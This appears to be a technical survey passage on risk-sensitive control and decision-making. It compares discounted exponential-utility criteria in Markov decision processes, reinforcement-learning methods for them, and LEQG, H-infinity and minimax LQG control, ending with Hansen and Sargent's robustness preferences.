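Many problems have no last step. To keep the total finite, designers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The obvious extension of Howard and Matheson's objective is the certainty equivalent of the discounted total:

−(1/κ) log E[exp(−κ Σ γ^t r_t)].

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, review this objective, which can be called the total criterion, alongside a step-by-step alternative. A reward at step t enters the exponential as κγ^t r_t. Measured in payoff units of that date, the agent's risk aversion is only κγ^t. The recursion still works, but it must value the next state with κγ in place of κ:

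V(s,κ) = max over a of {r(s,a) − (1/κ) log Σ q(s′|s,a) exp(−κγV(s′,κγ))}.

Let κ = 2 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent will choose between the running gamble and a sure 0.4 in ten steps' time. The effective κ is 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.697, at which the gamble is worth 0.415 in payoff units of that date, so the agent plans to gamble. When the date arrives, it applies κ = 2, values the gamble at 0.283 and takes the sure payoff. Its preference switches when the choice is eight steps away, because the effective κ then rises above 0.82 and the gamble is worth less than 0.4, although nothing has happened to justify the change.

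The agent can avoid the reversal by keeping its original schedule, using κ = 0.697 at step 10 even if it would choose a different value when planning afresh. Its policy then depends on the step as well as the state. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, shows that optimal policies exist for this objective but need not be stationary, meaning the same at every step. A planner can compute an optimal policy by adding the current discount weight to the state. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that an extended state of this kind turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, for exponential and other utilities.

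Keeping the schedule means that two copies of the agent in the same state will behave differently if one started earlier. By step 50 the effective κ is 0.01, and the agent is close to risk-neutral. In a finite problem with a single best risk-neutral policy, from some step on, the agent always follows that policy, a property that *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) calls ultimate stationarity.

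### The nested criterion

The alternative is to take a certainty equivalent at every step, with the same κ, and discount the result:

V(s) = max over a of {r(s,a) − (γ/κ) log Σ q(s′|s,a) exp(−κV(s′))}.

This nested criterion values the delayed gamble at 0.283, measured in payoff units at the gamble's own date, both in advance and on arrival, so the agent plans to take the sure 0.4 and does so. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the nested criterion always has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy, whereas the total criterion can lead to time-inconsistent plans.

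The two criteria differ in whether they discount nature's penalty. Under the total criterion, the penalty is λ per nat of distortion at every date, in today's units, but the harm that distortion can do shrinks by a factor of γ with each step. Nature therefore hardly distorts distant transitions. The nested criterion discounts the penalty at the same rate as the rewards, so a distant transition is as open to distortion as the next one.

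Some economists put the discount factor inside the exponential, as exp(−κγV(s′)), instead of outside it. Vitale does this to extend Whittle's control problems, which have no discounting. He points out that the change is equivalent to rescaling the risk parameter. For example, when γ = 0.9, κ = 2 with the factor inside gives the same values as κ = 1.8 with it outside.

An example in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of criterion can change which action an agent takes. With γ = 0.9, the agent chooses at each step between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky one with reward 1. The risky action has a 1 percent chance of sending the agent permanently to a state with reward −10 per step, a discounted total of −100. A risk-neutral agent always chooses the risky action, for an expected discounted total of 0.917. Under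 the nested criterion with κ = 0.1, the risky action has a value of −47.59 because tilting raises the 1 percent chance to 99.6 percent, so the agent always chooses the safe action. Under the total criterion, an agent that starts with κ = 0.1 and keeps its schedule also chooses the safe action at first. After about 37 steps, its effective κ is low enough that the agent chooses the risky action at every step from then on, although the bad state is still permanent.

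### A preference for early news

Under the nested criterion, a gamble's value depends on when the agent learns the result, even if it can do nothing with the information, so the criterion isn't the expected utility of any total. Suppose the coin will decide a payoff of 0 or 1 ten steps from now, again with κ = 2 and γ = 0.9. If the agent learns the result only when the payoff arrives, the gamble is worth 0.283 in units of that date. If it learns the result at the next step, the gamble is worth 0.405 in the same units, because discounting has already shrunk the stakes when the agent takes a certainty equivalent. The agent would give up 30 percent of the gamble's value to learn the result early. It would also prefer the gamble to a sure 0.4 if the result were announced early, but not if it were announced late. Under the total criterion, the date of the announcement makes no difference.

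In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, Strzalecki (2013) shows that this problem is general. He studies agents who are averse to ambiguity, discount in the standard way and evaluate the future one step at a time. Only those who take the lowest expected utility over a fixed set of models are indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. Discounting multiplies the expected utility under every model by the same factor, so taking the minimum before or after discounting gives the same result. With multiplier preferences, the degree of ambiguity aversion determines the attitude to timing, and a modeller cannot change one without changing the other. Strzalecki warns that when such a model fits asset prices, economists can't tell whether the fit comes from distrust of probabilities or from a preference for learning outcomes early.

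The nested criterion also penalizes risks that persist. One gamble pays 0 or 1 on a fresh coin toss at every future step, while another uses a single toss to fix the payoff at 0 or 1 forever. Both are worth 4.5 to a risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.9, who ignores correlation between dates. At κ = 2, the fresh tosses are worth 2.55 and the single toss only 0.312. Some people would want this aversion to lasting misfortune, but under the nested criterion they can't have it without also preferring early news.

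### Why exponentials are hard to learn

The recursions above require the transition probabilities, but reinforcement learning has to estimate values from observed transitions. Ordinary methods move a state's estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state observed. The logarithm makes this harder, because if an agent applies the certainty-equivalent formula to a single observation, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the payoff itself. For the running gamble, these payoffs average 0.5, but the certainty equivalent is 0.283.

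An algorithm can avoid this bias by learning Z = E[exp(−κR)] and taking the logarithm afterwards, since a single observation gives an unbiased estimate of Z. But Z can be too small or too large for the single-precision numbers common in machine learning, which range in magnitude from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. At κ = 1, a return of 200 makes Z about 10⁻⁸⁷, and a return of −200 makes it about 10⁸⁷.

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained networks to estimate Z directly on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. They tried β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The estimates and their gradients were almost zero when β was negative, which left the network little to learn from, and enormous when β was positive. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

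They fix this by having the network output log Z. The gradient of the squared error still contains a product of exponentials, but they rewrite it as one exponential factor times a term between −1 and 1. They then rescale the exponential factor within each batch and clip it. With these changes, the agent learned optimal policies under all four settings. CartPole is deterministic, however, so this experiment tests numerical stability but not caution. Granados and Pacheco also trained an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them, and report that it learned cautious policies with high returns in risky versions of simulated robot tasks. Their approximate gradient omits a term that is difficult to estimate, and their proof that it improves the policy covers only policies stored as a table.

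Udovichenko and colleagues change the loss function instead. Let δ be the current estimate V(s) minus the target r + V(s′). Their Itakura–Saito loss, named after a measure from speech processing, is

(1/κ²) E[exp(κδ) − κδ − 1].

It is smallest when E[exp(κδ)] = 1, which rearranges to the exponential recursion. For the running gamble at κ = 2, an estimate of 0.283 gives δ = 0.283 or −0.717. The two exponentials are 1.762 and 0.238, and they average 1. The loss depends only on δ, so adding 10 to every payoff changes nothing. The same shift multiplies the squared error in Z by exp(−40), which effectively stops learning. Large overestimates can still make the Itakura–Saito loss explode, since exp(κδ) grows quickly when δ is positive. (One of the paper's captions describes a positive δ as an underestimate, contrary to its own definition.)

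Udovichenko and colleagues prove that the minimizer is correct if the relevant expectations are finite and the loss attains its minimum. In a test on hedging a stock option at κ = 10, all five runs with the squared error in Z failed, while the new loss converged. An older "softplus" loss also converged, but it is correct only for Gaussian targets and varied more between runs at large κ. In a simulated warehouse where the items' probabilities of appearing changed after training, the new loss beat the squared error but only matched softplus, over three runs each. These findings therefore support the new loss more for its correct values than for better policies.

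The theory has no discounting, but some of the warehouse runs used γ = 0.99. Those runs relied on an approximation from earlier work, which replaces E[X^γ] with (E[X])^γ. This replacement turns the total criterion into a nested one.

### Q-learning and the amount of data

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state without building a model of the transitions. Thoppe and colleagues adapt it to the nested criterion with two algorithms. The first keeps a fast-moving estimate of the average exponential and uses its logarithm to update a slower estimate of the action values. The second updates the exponential values directly and takes logarithms at the end. Both converge with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions, the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and the agent keeps visiting every state and action.

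For the algorithm with two estimates, they also prove that the error after n samples can fall almost as fast as 1/√n, so making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data. This result assumes independent samples from all states and actions, as from a simulator. For the other algorithm, they prove a convergence rate only in a simplified one-dimensional case.

One of their theorems equates the nested value with the exponential utility of the discounted total. This equality is false when uncertainty resolves over several steps, because the proof works only if Jensen's inequality holds in both directions. With their scaling of κ, the gamble ten steps away is worth 0.283 on one side of the equation and 0.405 on the other. The convergence results still hold for the nested criterion.

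Any algorithm needs data about rare events. Suppose a policy earns 10 with near certainty but has a one-in-a-million chance of earning nothing. At κ = 2 its risk-sensitive value is only 6.9, yet 100,000 trials would probably include no case where it earns nothing.

Bahrami and colleagues measure this burden for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot explore. They assume finitely many states, rewards between 0 and 1, independent samples, and data that cover the states and actions an optimal policy would use. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, subtracts a penalty from the reward of poorly recorded actions, and solves the nested recursion. To come within ε of the best value, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to

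[exp(κ/(1 − γ)) + exp(−κ/(1 − γ)) − 2] / (κ²ε²),

multiplied by factors for the number of states, the coverage and the horizon. Their own algorithm's requirement has the same exponential form when ε is small, with a larger dependence on the horizon and on how rarely the optimal policy visits some states.

The quantity κ/(1 − γ) is the risk-aversion parameter times the largest possible discounted total. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, it equals 1, and the bound is 9 percent above its risk-neutral limit. Raising κ to 2 makes it 20, and the bound is then 1.2 million times that limit. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) consider a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action, which removes the problem of coverage. Bahrami and colleagues report that the lower bounds for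 that setting still contain the exponential. Learning a cautious policy from data alone is therefore practical only when κ is small enough, given the total at stake, unless the designer already knows something about the rare disasters.

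## Risk-sensitive linear control, its breakdown and H-infinity control

A planner usually has to solve the exponential Bellman recursion numerically, but an exact solution exists when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Simple formulas then show how caution changes the agent's actions and how large κ can be before every action has an infinite cost.

### The LEQG problem

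Let x be the state of a machine, such as its position and speed relative to a target, and let u be the control. The state follows

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,

where A and B are known matrices and w_t is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance W, independent from step to step. The total cost C is half the sum of x′Qx + u′Ru over all steps, plus half of x′Q_T x at the end. The matrices Q, Q_T and R set the cost of missing the target and the cost of control.

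Minimizing E[C] is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, a standard model in control engineering. The LEQG problem, with an E for "exponential", has the same system and cost, but the controller minimizes

(1/κ) log E[exp(κC)].

Jacobson (1973) introduced this criterion and solved the problem for a controller that observes the state exactly. As Dupuis and colleagues recount, he also showed that a deterministic game has the same solution. Whittle (1981) extended the theory to a controller that observes the state only through noisy measurements.

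### One step by hand

Suppose the state is a single number x and the next state is x + u + w, where u is the control and w is noise with variance σ². The cost is u²/2 + (x + u + w)²/2. A risk-neutral controller sets u = −x/2, which splits the cost equally between the control and the remaining distance. The noise adds σ²/2 to the expected cost but doesn't affect the choice of u.

For a risk-sensitive controller, write m = x + u for the expected next state. The expectation of exp(κ(m + w)²/2) is a Gaussian integral, and completing the square gives a criterion of

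u²/2 + m²/[2(1 − κσ²)] − (1/2κ) log(1 − κσ²),

provided that κσ² is below 1. Caution therefore multiplies the cost of missing the target by 1/(1 − κσ²). Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −x/(2 − κσ²).

With x = 1 and σ² = 1, the control is −0.5 at κ = 0, −0.667 at κ = 0.5 and −0.909 at κ = 0.9. The criterion rises from 0.75 to 1.026 and then to 1.734.

At κ = 0.5, the noise under the worst-case model has twice its nominal variance and a mean of 0.333, which pushes the state away from the target. The expected cost under this model is 1.444. Subtracting the relative-entropy penalty of 0.418 leaves 1.026, in agreement with the variational formula.

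Once κσ² reaches 1, the cost is infinite for every u. The probability density of a large shock w falls like exp(−w²/2σ²), while the exponential of its cost grows like exp(κw²/2). At κσ² = 1 the growth cancels the decline, so the integral diverges.

In its version of this example, *Risk Sensitive Utility* takes the critical value to be κσ² = 2, where the formula for u becomes infinite. This is too high, because the integral behind the formula has already diverged at κσ² = 1.5, even though the formula still gives a finite control of −2x.

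### The modified Riccati recursion

With many steps, the controller works backwards from the end. The value at each step is again quadratic, half of x′P_t x plus a constant, so the controller has to calculate only the matrix P_t. Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, derives the recursion by repeating the one-step calculation. First, caution replaces P_{t+1} with a larger matrix:

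P̃_{t+1} = P_{t+1} + κP_{t+1}(W⁻¹ − κP_{t+1})⁻¹P_{t+1}.

The best control is then u_t = K_t x_t, where

K_t = −(R + B′P̃_{t+1}B)⁻¹B′P̃_{t+1}A,

P_t = Q + K_t′RK_t + (A + BK_t)′P̃_{t+1}(A + BK_t).

At κ = 0, P̃ equals P and the equations reduce to the Riccati recursion for the ordinary problem. For positive κ, the matrix W⁻¹ − κP_{t+1} must be positive definite at every step, or the cost is infinite. Shaiju and Petersen, in *Formulas for Discrete Time LQR, LQG, LEQG and Minimax LQG Optimal Control*, call an equivalent requirement the risk-resistance condition.

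In the scalar case with A = B = Q = R = 1, the recursion becomes

P_t = 1 + P_{t+1}/[1 + (1 − κσ²)P_{t+1}].

Over a long horizon, P_t settles at the positive solution of P² − P = 1/(1 − κσ²). The control is then u = −(P − 1)x, so the feedback gain P − 1 is the fraction of the state that the control subtracts at each step. At κ = 0 the gain is 0.618. At κσ² = 1/2, P reaches 2 and the gain reaches 1. This is the breakdown point, because κσ²P = 1 there.

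The following values are for σ² = 1:

| κ | Feedback gain | Risk-sensitive cost per step | Average cost per step under the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| 0.25 | 0.758 | 1.158 | 0.836 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 1.752 | 0.903 |
| 0.49 | 0.987 | 3.707 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

As the controller approaches breakdown, its risk-sensitive cost grows without limit, but its average cost under the baseline never rises by more than 24 percent. A controller can therefore perform reasonably well on average even when its risk-sensitive cost is very large.

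The breakdown point is lower for longer problems because an early shock can add to the cost over more steps. The cost is finite only if κσ²P_{t+1} < 1 at every step, where P_{t+1} measures how costly a deviation will be from the next step onward. At the last step a shock affects only the final state, so P = 1 and the threshold is κσ² = 1. A shock one step earlier also requires a correction, which removes only part of it before the final state. The threshold is 0.586 for two steps and 0.519 for three, and it approaches 0.5 as the horizon grows. A value of κ that is safe in a short test can therefore be too large in a longer deployment.

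In these examples, a cautious controller acts more strongly than a risk-neutral one. Vitale finds the same in two economic models, where a risk-averse central bank changes interest rates more aggressively and a risk-averse monopolist produces more. In the central bank model, risk aversion makes inflation less volatile but does not change the variances of the output gap and the interest rate.

Stanford's slides compare three controllers on a chain of linked states, where only the final value of the last state matters and the cost of control rises along the chain. Raising κ from 0 to 1.25 increased the mean cost by 4.5 percent and lowered its standard deviation by 8 percent. At κ = 2, the mean was about 20 percent higher than at κ = 0, but the standard deviation was only 10 percent lower. The exponential criterion, evaluated at κ = 2, still fell from 0.792 to 0.735, which shows that rare large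 costs became less frequent or less severe.

### Neurotic breakdown and euphoria

Whittle called the failure at large κ "neurotic breakdown". *Risk Sensitive Utility*, drawing on Whittle's *Risk Sensitivity, a Strangely Pervasive Concept* (2002), describes a decision-maker whose "apprehension of uncertainties completely overrides the assurances given by known statistical behavior". In the scalar example, those assurances are the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution. They make large shocks rare enough to limit their effect on the criterion, but only while κ is below the threshold. At the threshold, the criterion assigns every action an infinitely bad value and so gives no reason to prefer one to another.

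A risk-seeking controller has a negative κ. In the scalar example, its criterion stays finite however negative κ becomes, because costs are never below zero and so exp(κC) never exceeds 1. The controller becomes more passive as κ falls. Over a long horizon, its gain drops to 0.366 at κσ² = −1 and approaches zero as κσ² falls further, because the criterion gives more weight to outcomes in which the noise brings the state back to the target.

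The optimistic counterpart of breakdown, which Whittle called "euphoria", can occur if the cost includes quadratic rewards. Suppose the agent gains half the square of the next state instead of losing it. Once κσ² falls to −1, large shocks are so attractive that every action appears infinitely good.

Random noise that an agent adds to its actions also brings breakdown closer. Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, study a controller that adds Gaussian noise to its controls to learn about an uncertain system. They replace the control cost with its average over this noise. With this convention, exploration noise with variance v in the one-step example has the same effect as raising σ² to σ² + v, so the cost is finite only if v is below 1/κ − σ².

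*Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Benchmarked Investment Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2026) derives a similar limit on how much an investor can explore. The limit is tighter when the investor is more risk-averse, when asset returns are more volatile, or when more time passes between trades. It disappears as risk sensitivity goes to zero.

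### Whittle's certainty-equivalence principle

In the ordinary LQG problem, a controller can ignore uncertainty when it chooses its action. It calculates the best control for a system without noise, then replaces any unknown quantity with its best estimate. This property is called certainty equivalence. (It is unrelated to the certainty equivalent of a gamble.)

A risk-sensitive controller cannot use the best estimates, but Whittle found a similar rule, which he set out in *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986). The rule uses a quantity that he called the stress. For one step of the scalar example, the stress is

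u²/2 + (x + u + w)²/2 − w²/(2κσ²).

The first two terms are the cost, and the third penalizes unlikely shocks. The controller chooses u to minimize the stress, while an imagined opponent chooses w to maximize it. The opponent's best choice is w = κσ²(x + u)/(1 − κσ²), and the controller's best reply is again u = −x/(2 − κσ²).

Replacing a random shock with a single worst value gives the exact control because the stress is quadratic. Integrating the exponential of a quadratic gives a constant times the exponential of the quadratic's maximum, and the constant here doesn't depend on u. The worst value of w is also the mean of the noise in nature's distorted model. Once κσ² reaches 1, the stress has no maximum in w and the method fails, which Vitale describes as the failure of a saddle-point condition.

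Whittle called the opponent the "phantom other". *Risk Sensitive Utility* states that the phantom opposes the controller when θ is negative, but under the notes' own sign convention this happens when θ is positive.

The principle becomes more useful when the state is hidden. Suppose the measurements so far give the current state a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance v. The opponent now also chooses the current state, with a penalty of (x − μ)²/(2κv) for moving it away from the estimate. If the cost includes half of the current state squared, as in the long-horizon example, the opponent chooses

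x̂ = μ/(1 − κvP),

where P is the Riccati value for the current state. The controller then acts as if it had observed x̂.

Suppose one step remains, with μ = 1, σ² = 1 and κ = 0.25. If the controller knows that the state is 1, its control is −0.571. If its estimate is 1 with a variance of 0.5, then x̂ is 1.244 and the control is −0.711. A risk-neutral controller chooses −0.5 in both cases.

The estimate that the controller acts on therefore depends on the costs. In ordinary LQG design, engineers can build the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems, without knowing the costs. In Shaiju and Petersen's formulas, only part of this separation survives when κ is positive. The controller still solves two recursions independently, one for P, backwards from the final cost, and one for the estimate's covariance, forwards from the initial uncertainty. But the second recursion now contains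 the cost matrix Q, because errors in costly directions matter more. The largest eigenvalue of the product of the covariance matrix and P must also be less than 1/κ at every step, so a controller can break down even if each recursion has a solution by itself.

### Why LQG needed a guarantee

Engineers developed a different approach to the worst case partly because LQG controllers can be fragile. A controller's margins are the errors in gain (the strength of the system's response) or timing (phase) that the system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Engineers already knew that when the controller observes the state, the ordinary quadratic design tolerates a gain error of a factor of two and a phase error of 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads in full "There are none," showed that no margins are guaranteed when the controller must estimate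 the state.

His proof is a counterexample with two states, one control and one measurement. One parameter sets the weight on the state in the cost, and another sets the intensity of the noise. If both are 60, the system becomes unstable when the actuator is 1 percent stronger than the designer assumed, or 8 percent weaker. Larger values make these margins arbitrarily small. Doyle noted that engineers had often used heavier state weights and larger assumed noise, hoping to make their designs less sensitive to error.

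The result means that optimality under the baseline guarantees nothing about nearby models, so the designer has to check the margins of each design. It does not mean that every LQG controller is fragile.

### H-infinity control as a game

H-infinity control, which Dupuis and colleagues trace to the engineer George Zames, provides such an assurance directly. It treats the disturbance w as an unknown signal with no probability distribution. Starting from the target, the controller must satisfy

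Σ(x_t² + u_t²) ≤ γ² Σw_t²

for every disturbance with a finite sum of squares, called its energy. The number γ limits how much the system can amplify a disturbance, so a smaller γ is a stronger guarantee. The smallest γ for which a given controller satisfies the inequality is the system's H-infinity norm. It is also the system's largest amplification of a steady oscillation of any frequency.

To see this as a game, move the disturbance term to the left and divide by two. The controller must keep

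½Σ(x_t² + u_t²) − (γ²/2)Σw_t²

at or below zero, while an opponent chooses the disturbance to make it as large as possible. This is Whittle's stress summed over time, with γ² in place of 1/(κσ²). For noise with unit variance,

γ² = 1/κ = λ.

The penalty also follows from relative entropy. Shifting the mean of unit-variance Gaussian noise by w produces a divergence of w²/2 nats, so nature's penalty is λw²/2. Nature can also change the noise's variance, as in the one-step example, but this adds only a constant to the value and doesn't affect the best control.

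For any γ above the smallest achievable value, many controllers satisfy the inequality. Glover and Doyle show in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (1988) that the one that maximizes an entropy integral is the steady-state risk-sensitive optimal controller. Their journal paper, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H_∞-norm bound* (1988), uses the solutions of two Riccati equations to describe every controller that meets the bound.

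The entropy here is a property of the system's frequency response and is different from relative entropy. In the scalar example, let G(ω) be the sum of x² and u² that an oscillation of frequency ω produces, per unit of disturbance energy. The risk-sensitive cost per step is then −γ²/2 times the average of log(1 − G(ω)/γ²) over all frequencies. Minimizing the cost therefore maximizes this average, which is the entropy integral up to a positive factor. The logarithm falls steeply as G approaches γ², so the controller keeps G away from γ² at every frequency.

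At κ = 0.4, for example, γ² is 2.5, and every constant gain between 0.817 and 1.072 satisfies the inequality. The maximum-entropy choice is 0.884, the gain in the table above.

### The smallest γ in the scalar example

Suppose the controller uses u = −kx with a constant gain k between 0 and 1. The worst disturbance is then a constant push. A push of 1 at every step moves the state to 1/k, where the control of −1 exactly offsets the push. The system therefore produces 1/k² + 1 for each unit of disturbance energy. (A permanent push has infinite energy, but a very long one comes as close as one likes to this ratio.)

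The ratio is 3.618 at the risk-neutral gain of 0.618, falls to 2 at k = 1, and rises again for larger gains, where the controller overshoots and the worst disturbance alternates in sign. At k = 1, each shock w moves the state by w and the controller applies a correction of −w, so the ratio is 2 for every disturbance. The smallest γ is therefore √2, which corresponds to the breakdown point, κ = 1/γ² = 1/2.

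A controller with memory cannot do better. If γ² is 1.9, κ is 0.526, above the three-step threshold of 0.519, so the opponent can make the game's value arbitrarily large within three steps, whatever the controller does. Breakdown thus corresponds to requiring more protection against disturbances than any controller can provide.

The same calculation shows that the risk-neutral controller, which has a gain of 0.618, has infinite cost under the exponential criterion once κ reaches 1/3.618, or 0.276. A designer who wants a finite exponential cost at κ = 0.4 therefore has to change the controller.

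When the state is hidden, *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* gives the exact condition for a controller to achieve a given γ. Two Riccati equations must have suitable solutions, and the largest eigenvalue of the solutions' product must be less than γ². With γ² = 1/κ, this is the same kind of joint condition that connects estimation and control in the LEQG problem.

H-infinity design does not restore a universal margin of the sort Doyle looked for. In some systems even the smallest achievable γ is large, so the guarantee is weak, but the method has the advantage that the designer finds this out during the design.

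### Model errors and minimax LQG

A model error often produces a disturbance that grows with the state. Suppose the true system is x_{t+1} = (1 + a)x_t + u_t + w_t, where a is an unknown number between −0.2 and 0.2. The error adds a disturbance of ax_t, which contributes a²x_t²/2 to the relative entropy at each step. No fixed budget for total relative entropy covers this error over an unlimited horizon, because the total keeps growing.

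Minimax LQG control solves this problem by letting the budget grow with the state. In the example, the total relative entropy may be at most half of 0.04 times the expected sum of x². Shaiju and Petersen convert such a limit into a penalty with weight τ. The result is an ordinary LEQG problem with κ = 1/τ and a higher cost on the state. Each τ gives a valid upper bound on the true expected cost, and the designer picks the τ with the lowest bound. (They print the constraint with a sum of squared disturbances where their later formulas require half that sum, which is the relative entropy.)

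For the scalar system with unit noise, the best value of τ is about 8, which gives a gain of 0.734. The bound guarantees an average cost of at most 1.187 per step. If the model is exactly right, this controller's average cost is 0.828, compared with 0.809 for the risk-neutral controller. If a is 0.2, its average cost is 0.983, compared with 1.045 for the risk-neutral one. The bound is well above both 0.828 and 0.983 because it also covers errors that change over time, depend nonlinearly on the state or alter the noise, as long as they stay within the budget.

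Ugrinovskii and Petersen (2005), in *Minimax LQG Control for Uncertain Systems with a Normalised Coprime Factor Uncertainty*, describe the aim as combining the performance of LQG with the robustness of H-infinity control. They acknowledge that the result depends largely on how well the chosen set of models matches the real uncertainty. Relative-entropy constraints had worked less well for errors in both the numerator and the denominator of a system's transfer function, the ratio that describes its response to inputs. The paper extends the method to these errors by changing the reference distribution.

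Dupuis and colleagues apply relative-entropy bounds to nonlinear systems in continuous time. They assume that the risk-sensitive cost grows no faster than in proportion to time. Then for every disturbance to the drift with finite average power,

average output power ≤ γ² × average disturbance power + a constant,

where power is energy per unit of time. The constant represents the effect of the baseline noise, which continues even without a model error. As the noise shrinks to zero, the risk-sensitive problem turns into a deterministic game, and if the constant also vanishes, the inequality becomes the H-infinity bound.

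From this inequality they derive a stochastic version of the small gain theorem, a basic result about feedback. If one system amplifies signals by at most γ₁ and another by at most γ₂, connecting them in a loop keeps every signal's average power finite as long as γ₁γ₂ is below 1. A model error can be treated as the second system. In the scalar example, the risk-neutral controller amplifies disturbances to the state by at most 1/0.618, so the theorem guarantees stability for any error a smaller than 0.618 in size. This limit is exact for positive errors, since the true system becomes unstable at a = 0.618. With a controller gain of 1, the limit rises to 1.

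### What each guarantee covers

An H-infinity bound holds for every disturbance of finite energy, including those that the baseline excludes. Suppose the state consists of a position and a velocity, and the baseline has noise only in the velocity. A KL adversary cannot push the position directly, because any such push would have infinite relative entropy. An H-infinity designer can account for such a push by including a disturbance that acts on the position. To get the same protection from a KL penalty, the designer has to add artificial noise to the position in the baseline.

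The H-infinity bound also doesn't depend on how the disturbances are distributed. With a gain of 1 in the scalar example, the average of x² + u² is at most twice the average of w², whether the noise has the assumed variance or ten times as much. A KL bound requires the relative entropy between the true noise and the baseline, which is infinite in continuous time if the baseline volatility is wrong by any amount.

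Unlike the H-infinity bound, a KL penalty accounts for performance under ordinary noise. At γ² = 2.5, the gains of 0.817 and 1.072 both meet the bound, but their average costs under the baseline are 0.862 and 1.081. Engineers who also want good average performance have to add a second criterion, such as the entropy integral, to choose between gains that meet the bound.

Relative entropy also has a meaning when a disturbance has no energy to measure, as when a machine either fails or keeps working.

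## Hansen and Sargent's multiplier and constraint preferences

Unlike an engineer's machine, the households and investors in an economic model can have doubts about the model they use to make forecasts. But under rational expectations, the usual assumption in macroeconomics, they know the exact probabilities that govern their economy. Econometricians who study the same economy have limited data, and their statistical tests often cast doubt on their models. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) give the people in the model the same doubts as the econometricians.

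Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker has one approximating model, the baseline q, and suspects that it is wrong but cannot say how. The decision-maker looks for a rule that works acceptably under every model that the available data could hardly distinguish from q, rather than listing the alternatives and giving each a probability, as a Bayesian would. The set of models needs some limit, because an agent who allows for too many kinds of error may find little of value to say about the decision, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*.

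### Two preferences and their families

Multiplier preferences rank acts by the penalized worst case at a fixed λ, and constraint preferences by the lowest expected utility over a KL ball of fixed radius η. Both are cases of the variational preferences that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006. Let f be an act, which gives a payoff in each state of the world, and let u be the utility of payoffs. A variational agent values f at

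min over p of {E_p[u(f)] + c(p)},

where c(p) is the price nature pays for using the model p. The function c is convex, never negative, and zero for at least one model. Multiplier preferences set c(p) = λ KL(p‖q). Constraint preferences set it to zero inside the KL ball and to infinity outside.

Any c that takes only the values zero and infinity gives max-min expected utility, the theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in which the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of models. Their axioms imply that such a set exists for any agent whose preferences satisfy them, but do not single out any model in it. An economist who wants to apply the theory must therefore specify the set. Hansen and colleagues consider it a practical advantage that their approach generates the set from one model and one number.

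The function c also measures caution. Call one agent more uncertainty averse than another if it prefers a sure payoff to an uncertain act whenever the other does. For two variational agents with the same unbounded utility function, this holds exactly when the first agent's c is nowhere higher than the second's, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Lowering λ or raising η therefore makes an agent more cautious. But this ordering cannot rank a multiplier agent against a constraint agent, because neither agent's c is lower everywhere. For distorted models inside the ball, c is zero for the constraint agent and positive for the multiplier agent. Outside the ball, it is infinite for the constraint agent but can be finite for the multiplier agent. That is why the two agents matched on the running gamble disagreed in both directions,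 with the constraint agent bolder when the stakes doubled and more timid when they shrank to a cent.

### The game in continuous time

Hansen and colleagues (2006) take a diffusion as the baseline. Nature can shift its drift but not its volatility. If nature moves the mean of the noise by h standard deviations per unit of time, relative entropy grows at the rate h²/2, and nature incurs a penalty at the rate λh²/2.

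Let s be the effect of a one-standard-deviation shock on the agent's continuation value, the value of everything still to come. Nature's shift h lowers this value at the rate hs. The most harmful shift after the penalty is h = s/λ, which leaves a net loss of s²/(2λ). With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, nature shifts the mean by 0.2, which lowers the value by 0.02, and the penalty adds back 0.01. An agent that trusts its model but subtracts 1/(2λ) times the variance of its continuation value loses the same 0.01. This is the continuous-time form of the equivalence between a penalized worst case and risk sensitivity.

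Hansen and colleagues discount relative entropy at the same rate as utility, as in the nested criterion. If they required the undiscounted total to be finite over an infinite future, any long-run average that converges under q would converge to the same value under the distorted model. Nature's distortions would then have to fade, and so would the agent's fear of them. A permanent shift of 0.1 standard deviations per year has infinite undiscounted relative entropy, but at a discount rate of 3 percent the total is only 0.167 nats. Ten years of data contain just 0.05 nats of evidence for the shift. The agent would detect it with endless data, but because it discounts the future, it cares mostly about the years before then.

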